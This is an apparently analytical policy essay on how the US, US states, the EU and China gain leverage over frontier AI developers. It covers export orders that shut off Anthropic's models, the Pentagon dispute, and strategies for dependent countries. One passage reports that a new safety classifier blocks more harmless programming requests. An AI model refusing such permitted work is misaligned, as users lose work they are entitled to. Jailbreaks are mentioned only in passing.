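Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about products that might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Under such rules, the department can privately notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. Officials have often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

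Lawyers disagree about whether a company exports a model when a foreigner uses it over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department took the same view of cloud software in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, and Mayer Brown says companies have relied on them widely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, evidently believing that existing law did not cover it.

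The government's best reply is that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the export rules let companies give foreigners in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If giving someone a program in that form isn't an export, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat a chat with Fable as one.

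The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), was more sympathetic to the government. He suggested that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain what an attacker needs to build a cyberweapon. But Lutnick's letter, which became public the next day, covered the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer. Rozenshtein thought a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about whether they were.

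No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once foreign access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Its models stayed off during the talks, so it lost sales each day. An order of doubtful legality can therefore be very effective for a few weeks, and a frontier model can lose some of its lead in about that time.

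### What each side gave up

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a drawback for users that Anthropic accepted. The gain in safety may have been small. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's demonstration, every model it tried could write the same attack code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in the results of these tests, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge.

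Anthropic's promises about future models probably matter more. It said it would give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, let officials test the safeguards before release, report serious misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had been doing some of this voluntarily for nearly two years, but after June a broken promise could have legal consequences. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

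The government settled for a defence against one known way to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). Anthropic says no developer can yet provide a model that nobody can jailbreak. The government also had reasons to end the ban. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and some federal agencies were without Mythos until 26 June. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off at will.

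A less visible effect may be that the government loses information. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned in Nolan's article that developers might become less open with officials about their models. Amazon's report led to a worldwide shutdown, so a developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model now has a reason to fix it before telling anyone.

### The Pentagon's dispute with its own supplier

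The US government also buys AI, and in 2026 it lost a dispute with Anthropic over what it had bought. Claude was then the only frontier model on the military's classified networks. In January, American forces had reportedly used it in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national-security work but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the phrase. Anthropic refused on the 26th, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion.

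Hegseth had threatened two penalties. He could declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and remove its products, or he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make the company supply Claude on his terms. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Hegseth chose the first and formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. But the order to remove Claude allowed up to 180 days, which is a long time to keep using a product if it is dangerous. It is still a short time to replace Claude, which was embedded in classified systems. In the terms used earlier, the military was highly sensitive to losing Claude at once but expected to be less vulnerable after six months.

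The department had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one designation in March, and in August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk. This fear of dependence resembles Ukraine's worry about Starlink, although the Pentagon had many more alternatives.

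Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that show no sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

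Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because they were conditions of a contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 5 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue even if the department had paid the full amount in one year. Anthropic gave up the contract and kept both prohibitions. A company cannot avoid an export order by giving up a contract, so Commerce officials were able to get Anthropic's two best models shut down in an evening.

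The supply-chain designation falls between buying and regulating, because it also bars other companies from using Claude in the systems they run for the Pentagon and so affects sales to which the department is not a party. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a trade association of technology companies, objects that contractors can no longer be sure which conduct will count as a risk. If a company could lose much of its private business by refusing a military contract's terms, the Pentagon would have something close to a regulator's power without having to make a rule or follow a regulator's procedures. Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which would have given the Pentagon that power, but the formal order was much narrower.

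### California and New York

State governments can also regulate a developer because of where it is located. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing, with stricter duties for those that earn more than $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

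New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It covers models that companies develop or offer in the state. New York has offices of the leading developers but none of their headquarters, so its power to enforce depends more than California's on developers wanting customers in the state.

Neither law carries a large penalty. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A state can easily collect a fine from a company on its territory, but legislators still have to set the fine high enough to deter violations.

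California can do more through its courts. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that on 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, calling the break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case does not depend on whether OpenAI had sold the models involved. If the state wins, a judge could order the company to change how it tests models, and managers who ignored the order would be in contempt of a court in their own state. By early December OpenAI had not had to change anything because of the case, so it is evidence only of what California can try.

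A company can leave a state more easily than it can leave the United States. In 2025, while California's attorney general was reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of the state. OpenAI said it had no such plans. That October, the attorney general let the restructuring proceed and announced concessions from OpenAI, including a commitment to stay in California. He used his power over the company partly to keep it there, as Lindblom's account of governments and investment would predict. States also face federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

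### Requests without a public order

On 3 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. A small team was to do any further work in close coordination with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, and officials feared that China might steal the results.

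The two companies replied with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and kept their methods secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone attack widely used codes. The statement announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as opposing limits on such research.

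It is still uncertain what the government asked for and what it got. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked for a pause but that it is unclear whether every company agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), published two days later, reports that the agency disputed such accounts. The companies publicly adopted the measures that would protect their findings from theft, which they had good reasons to want anyway, but did not publicly accept the one that would have held back their research.

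Other demands that year show more clearly when asking is enough.

| Demand in 2026 | Form | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Let the Pentagon use Claude for anything lawful | A contract term with a deadline | Anthropic refused |
| Withdraw Fable 5 | A request by telephone | Anthropic refused |
| Get a licence for every foreign user | A legal order with criminal penalties | Anthropic shut both models down within hours |
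| Limit the first release of GPT-5.6 | A request, two weeks after that order | OpenAI agreed |
| Pause cryptography research | A reported request | Unknown; neither company announced a pause |

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government knew about, because officials had asked it to. OpenAI had received no order, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models in one evening. A person familiar with the June order had told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." OpenAI may also have agreed with some of the officials' concerns, although it called the limited release a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable.

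VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that this is "like a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, public orders are a poor measure of how much power Washington has over developers. The Australian broadcasting tribunal worked in a similar way, since its power to take a station off the air meant that it seldom had to. Secret requests also have a weakness as regulation, because customers and courts can't check whether there was a good reason for them, and outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it is cooperating has changed its conduct.

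### Protecting developers from foreign regulators

A home government can also use its power on a developer's behalf. If the United States threatens tariffs when the EU fines an American company, the EU has to weigh the harm to its carmakers and farmers when deciding whether to enforce its own rule. In the model, the tariff threat raises D without the developer having to threaten to leave. It does so even for a sanction that would otherwise do Europe almost no harm, such as a fine on a company that goes on serving its customers.

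In November 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick openly linked relief from tariffs on European goods to changes in the EU's digital rules. The next month, after the Commission had fined X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The ban targeted an individual who had helped make the law, much as other governments have threatened a company's managers.

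The Commission nevertheless fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act on 23 July 2026: €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its app store. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which the United States had used to impose tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Such an investigation usually takes up to a year, according to Perugini in *Europe's regulatory double bind*.

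The fine shows that American threats do not always stop the Commission from acting. The threats may still have made it more cautious, since the law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a firm's worldwide turnover and this one was less than 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's. But the Commission seldom imposes fines near the maximum, and outsiders cannot tell how much American pressure lowered this one, if at all.

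It is equally hard to say how American pressure affected the AI Act. In July the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, by sixteen months for systems such as hiring and credit-scoring software and by two years for AI built into other products. Perugini argues that Europe loses control whether it enforces its rules or retreats from them. He concedes that the technical standards for the high-risk rules were not ready and that it is impossible to tell from public sources how much American pressure contributed to the delay. He omits the important contrary evidence that the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which concern the leading American developers most directly, took effect on schedule on 2 August, nine days after Trump's threat.

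Smaller countries may be less able to resist pressure from a developer's home government. Canada reportedly came close to exempting Meta from its news law as part of a trade deal with the United States, and no change in Meta's Canadian business explained the offer. A foreign regulator that considers only how much the developer needs its market will therefore misjudge its own position, because the developer's home government may need that market much less than the developer does.

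But the US government's protection is conditional. The administration that defended Google in July had shut off Anthropic's models in June without warning European customers. A developer that relies on its government for protection against the EU becomes even more dependent on that government.

### China's draft export controls

China is building similar powers through published rules. AsiaOne reported that on 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of those technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

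The draft covers a Chinese company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Lutnick's letter treated such use as an export, so Anthropic would have had to apply for a licence to serve users in Europe. A Chinese developer could keep serving them under the draft. Beijing could presumably stop the service by other means, since the developer's staff and computers are in China.

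Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and later open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. But officials can refuse or delay even a simplified licence, so countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models may come to need Beijing's permission for the next version.

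## How a dependent regulator can gain leverage

In the bargaining model, a threat to exclude a provider works only if complying costs less than the provider's stake (V − X + A) and the country would lose less without the product (D) than it gains by enforcing the rule (B). If either condition fails, the government can try to change these quantities. It also has to consider the developer's home government, which can stop the supply even if the developer wants to continue.

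| Proposal | What it changes | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers, and smaller or open-weight models | Lowers D | Within months, for routine work |
| A model built jointly by several countries | Lowers D for harder work | After two years or more |
| Pooled markets and joint purchasing | Raises V and limits X | As members agree on rules and renew contracts |
| Hosting data centres for American developers | Raises A | After 18 to 24 months at best |
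| Joint control of chip-making supplies | Raises the cost to the United States of cutting others off | At once as a threat, later as a shortage |
| Graduated sanctions and prior commitments | Raises q, the provider's belief in the threat | Once they are in law |

### Finding substitutes

The cheapest step is to buy from several developers. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks that need different remedies. An exporter may raise its prices, send its scarce computing capacity elsewhere, or cut the importer off. A country can resist price rises if it owns the software that connects AI models to its work and avoids data-centre contracts that tie it to one developer. It can guard against shortages by buying computing from several companies and regions, since it can't stockpile AI as it can oil. Leicht suggests preparing for a cut-off with secure data centres for national-security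 work and a second-rank developer, such as Mistral, that European allies keep as a joint fallback.

Switching between suppliers mostly takes programming and testing time, and being able to switch makes a threat to exclude one developer more believable. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all obey the same government, so having all three as suppliers is little protection against an American order that covers the whole industry.

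In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz recommends moving large amounts of repetitive work to smaller models that Europeans run themselves. He notes that frontier models often make this possible, because they can produce training data for the smaller models and grade their answers. A country is therefore better off preparing its substitutes while it still has access to the best models.

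For harder work, several countries could build a model together. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, proposes an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier. They argue that business customers can change AI providers easily, so a decent cheap model limits what the leading providers can charge. When they wrote, MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They also think most organisations are held back more by their inability to reorganise their work than by the lack of a cleverer model. A tax authority that uses AI to find fraud, for example, still has to justify each decision and hear appeals. If they are right, such a model would remove most of D.

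They call the project affordable, partly because private investment in AI in 2025 was only $12.4 billion in China, against $286 billion in the United States. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the comparison makes the project look more affordable than it is.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that such a "fast-follower" is useless when a country most needs it. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, followers can no longer study or imitate them, and if it doesn't, a country can import them. But a mediocre European model could make the Commission's threats more believable while American models remained on sale, much as Brazil won price cuts on HIV drugs by threatening to license copies. Leicht grants that followers slightly weaken American developers' leverage.

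Leicht considers a true frontier model the only complete protection and estimates that it would cost $500 billion over four years. About $275–300 billion would buy some three million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres for them. Staff would cost $65 billion, and another $80 billion would go towards reducing domestic opposition, for instance through cheaper electricity. He presents these figures as order-of-magnitude guesses. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could start the project and might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting. Every six months of delay would add about $100 billion, according to the interview summary by Reed (2026).

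The project would need American chips, and at first American coding agents, so the US government could stop it early. Leicht expects no treasury to pay for it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a more hopeful case, citing CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus succeeded, but it took about three decades to deliver as many aircraft as Boeing.

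### Pooling markets and purchases

When countries act together, they put more of a provider's sales at risk and take away some of its alternatives. In the earlier example, a firm made 6 a year in a country but could earn 5 elsewhere with the freed capacity, so its stake was 1. Suppose "elsewhere" was a second country of the same size, and the next-best customers would pay only 3 for each country's share of the capacity. If both countries closed their markets, the firm would lose 12 and recover 6. Its stake would be 6, which is six times what it had in the first country alone, although the combined market is only twice as large. Countries would probably gain less leverage over AI developers by acting together, because American customers and the developers' own research could absorb many of the freed chips.

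Pooling does not reduce what each country would lose by excluding the provider. It also gives the United States a reason to offer one member a private deal. Leicht doubts that Britain would turn down an offer of an exemption from export controls and large data-centre investments, so he wants any coalition's members to contribute money they cannot take back.

Joint purchasing needs less unity because a few ministries can start it. Shamir suggests common procurement standards and, more ambitiously, a project like the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European governments bought together. The Eurofighter also shows the difficulties, since France left the project in 1985 to build its own aircraft and the Eurofighter did not enter service until 2003. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* treats agreement on procurement standards as a condition for any alternative to the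 American and Chinese systems.

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea promise to buy from one another's companies for hospitals, electricity grids, railways and similar systems, where control matters more than price. This would mainly lower D by giving alternative suppliers steady income. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years.

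### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is discussing its own purchasing law. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, argues that Europe has too little computing capacity and depends on too few foreign suppliers. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission fears that a foreign government's decision could interrupt services. It wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and to help public bodies buy together.

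The proposal would sort cloud services for the public sector into four "assurance levels", with stricter conditions for more sensitive work. It would also encourage public bodies to use several suppliers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Parliament and the member states were still considering it in mid-November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reported that several European organisations supported the proposal, while others, mostly non-European, called it discriminatory.

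Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, makes that complaint for CCIA, a technology trade association. Barczentewicz objects that the top level would shut American-owned providers out of defence and intelligence, where he thinks Europe most needs the best AI. An exception at a lower level for "associated" countries seems to exclude any country that restricts exports of advanced technology, which would rule out the United States. Buyers with no reasonable alternative could also ask for an exemption, but they might first have to hold a tender that failed. Barczentewicz's objection is serious, though a sudden cut-off would also do the most damage in defence and intelligence.

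Other critics think the proposal would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) conclude that the proposal would probably preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence as an information security problem instead of using public money to build up open European alternatives.

The Act would have partly offsetting effects on a regulator's leverage. It could gradually lower D in the public sector. But an American company already barred from sensitive contracts could no longer lose them, so it would also have less at stake in Europe. The Act would strengthen the regulator only if the substitutes it encouraged were worth more to Europe than the ability to threaten companies with the loss of those contracts.

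### Hosting data centres in return for access

Leicht, Shamir and Barczentewicz all propose using the shortage of computing power to Europe's advantage. Leicht gave the most detailed version in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A country would offer a developer about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years. In return, the developer would promise in writing to sell that country every model it sells in the United States.

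The developer or a cloud company might pay for the buildings, but the host would have to provide land, electricity and quick permits. Leicht puts the usual time for a large data centre at 18 to 24 months, and a developer gains little from a country where it takes four years. Europe's high energy prices, limited space and reliance on bank loans all slow construction, according to GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions*. The proposed Act would limit permitting to twelve months for projects in special zones. Barczentewicz points out that it leaves environmental review in place and gives nobody a right to a grid connection, so a company could have its permit and still wait years for power.

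The best objection comes from a reader's comment under Shamir's article. The June 2026 order applied to Anthropic as a company, including its foreign staff in the United States, so Anthropic would have to obey even if Europe hosted every server. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) agrees that hosting would not prevent a cut-off, though it might help in negotiations.

Barczentewicz replies that if the same European data centres also served Americans, a cut-off would hurt American customers too. That would worry Washington more than a developer's lost foreign sales. But if the United States banned only sales to Europeans, the developer could keep using its European servers for Americans. American customers would suffer only if Europe withheld the capacity in response, or if the order also stopped the developer from sending new models to servers abroad, as the June order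 did unless the developer had a licence. Hosting therefore deters a cut-off mainly if the host has the legal right to take the capacity back and is willing to exercise that right.

Leicht relies more on lobbying. He expects Nvidia and the developers to ask Washington to exempt countries where they have invested, because they would not want to break their contracts. He admits that equal access to the American market would not have helped in June, when Americans lost Fable too, and would not cover models like Mythos that only selected organisations can use. He thinks a country would also have to meet American security standards to get those models, including limits on its companies' ties to China.

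In a June 2026 interview, Leicht said that no deal he knew of included guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates had a weak position because it needed American permission even to import the chips. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after American negotiators brought up food standards in December 2025, and OpenAI later pulled back from a British data-centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht concludes that countries should make these deals with developers, because a deal with Washington can become tied to an unrelated dispute.

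Hosting a data centre may also improve access more than enforcement. A increases only if the regulator can lawfully withhold the data centre when the developer breaks an AI rule. A government that has expanded its grid to attract the investment may be reluctant to lose it, in which case the data centre gives the developer leverage over the government.

### ASML and other chip supplies

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The factories that make Nvidia's chips need these machines. Leicht proposes that a coalition use such supplies as a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the coalition's AI project, the members would restrict supplies of machines, materials and, if Japan and South Korea joined, memory chips. He hopes that Nvidia would then press Washington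 to let the sales continue.

The Netherlands depends in turn on the United States, which limits how freely it can use ASML as leverage. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but the machines contain American parts, and ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. American "foreign direct product" rules also apply US export law to some equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings notes. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government let a licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse. In 2023 the United States extended its own controls to some older ASML machines that the Dutch still allowed the company to sell, and the Netherlands adopted matching restrictions in 2024. If the Netherlands tried to withhold machines from America's suppliers, Washington could block exports of the light sources.

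Both sides would lose from a Dutch embargo on EUV machines, but the Netherlands might lose sooner. Most of the machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would first hurt countries that Europe would want as allies. Chip factories could also keep using the machines they already have, although they would eventually need ASML's engineers and spare parts.

The blogger guywj writes in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML has given Europe almost no leverage and attracted more American pressure, because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade. The essay still recommends combining ASML with Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy to bargain for access to models. This would cost far less than Leicht's $500 billion project, and if the coalition broke up, its members would have learned without spending that much that they could not have built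 a model together either.

Brookings opposes using these supplies as a threat, because that would provoke the confrontation the allies want to avoid. It prefers to make the mutual dependence more visible. Even that could meet American resistance. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance that the EU joined in June. The draft said countries could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with American expectations. Nobody has confirmed that the department sent it.

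### Nvidia's sales to China

Shamir cites Nvidia's sales to China as a sign that a valuable market can protect a country's access to American technology. China provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025, and the company lobbied hard to keep that revenue.

The United States had nevertheless barred Nvidia's best chips from China in 2022 and, a year later, the weaker versions that Nvidia designed to replace them. In April 2025 it also required a licence for the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent, but not of Nvidia's newest generation of chips. In June 2026 Leicht still described the administration as hesitant to restrict sales to China.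 Brookings cited the H20 that September as evidence that governments can restrict access, even though the United States had reversed its decision on the chip.

China's large market gave it a powerful advocate in Washington and access to chips below the frontier, on terms that changed repeatedly. But market size may not have been the main reason even for this limited access. Leicht thinks American officials feared that a ban would push China into making its own chips, and Beijing strengthened that fear in 2025 by discouraging its companies from buying the H20. He argues that Europe would not get the same treatment, because it could not produce its own chips within five years. The case therefore supports investing in substitutes at least as much as relying on market size.

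### Making threats believable

A regulator could make its existing power more credible without changing the market. The AI Office could follow Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid by fining a developer for a late incident report, then restricting a single feature, and withdrawing a model only after repeated refusals. A developer that has just been penalized has more reason to believe the regulator will take the next step.

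Legislators could make some enforcement steps automatic, such as a fine that grows every day until the developer answers. Such a fine would be more believable than an automatic ban, because Europe could tolerate it for months. These reforms cost little money, but the EU might need a year or more to amend its law, and an automatic rule can punish an honest mistake as severely as defiance.

The EU can use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, to resist threats from a firm's home government. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on intellectual property rights. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states then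 decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred, usually within eight to ten weeks. The EU must try to negotiate before it retaliates.

If the United States threatened tariffs over a fine on an AI developer, the threat would fit that definition well. The prospect of retaliation could discourage such tariffs and so keep D from rising. The June order would probably not qualify, because Leicht and others trace it to American worries about cybersecurity and treat Europe's loss of access as a side effect.

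The EU did not use the instrument in its first two years. In July 2025 the EU accepted American tariffs of 15 per cent on most of its exports. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, and President Macron of France called for the instrument to be used. Trump withdrew the threat within days. The prospect of retaliation may have helped, but share prices had also fallen, and he had just announced an outline agreement on Greenland with NATO's secretary general. The best reason to doubt the instrument is that Europe relies on American weapons and intelligence, especially in Ukraine, and a government that fears losing them may vote against retaliation over software.

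### Looser rules and further demands

A government that mainly wants access could try to reduce C, the provider's cost of complying, instead of increasing its leverage. It would then need no threat, and the firm would have less reason to delay a product or leave. Apple and Meta have withheld features from Europe and blamed its rules, and OpenAI gave copyright law as one reason for pulling back from its British project. Reducing C is also quick and costs the treasury almost nothing. Barczentewicz similarly argues that faster permits and grid connections would attract more computing than subsidies would.

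The argument for looser rules is strong where a rule is expensive and does little good. But looser rules cannot protect a country from a foreign government's order, and the June order had nothing to do with European regulation. Looser rules don't guarantee a developer's cooperation either. Britain has no binding law on frontier models, yet its testers did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. Dropping a rule would also leave the public bearing more of the risk that the rule was meant to reduce.

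Opponents of concessions argue that they lead to new demands. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks, and American negotiators then objected to Canada's news law. The EU accepted a tariff deal that July, and by November Lutnick was tying further tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. These concessions may have encouraged the new demands, but the United States might have made them anyway, and Canada and the EU may have avoided worse tariffs by conceding.

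Whether a concession leads to further demands depends partly on who receives it. A developer that objects to one costly test may be satisfied when the regulator drops it, while a foreign government can come back with new demands on behalf of its farmers or carmakers. A country can limit this risk by making concessions in stages. For example, it could release grid capacity to a developer one year at a time, for as long as local customers keep getting the developer's new models.
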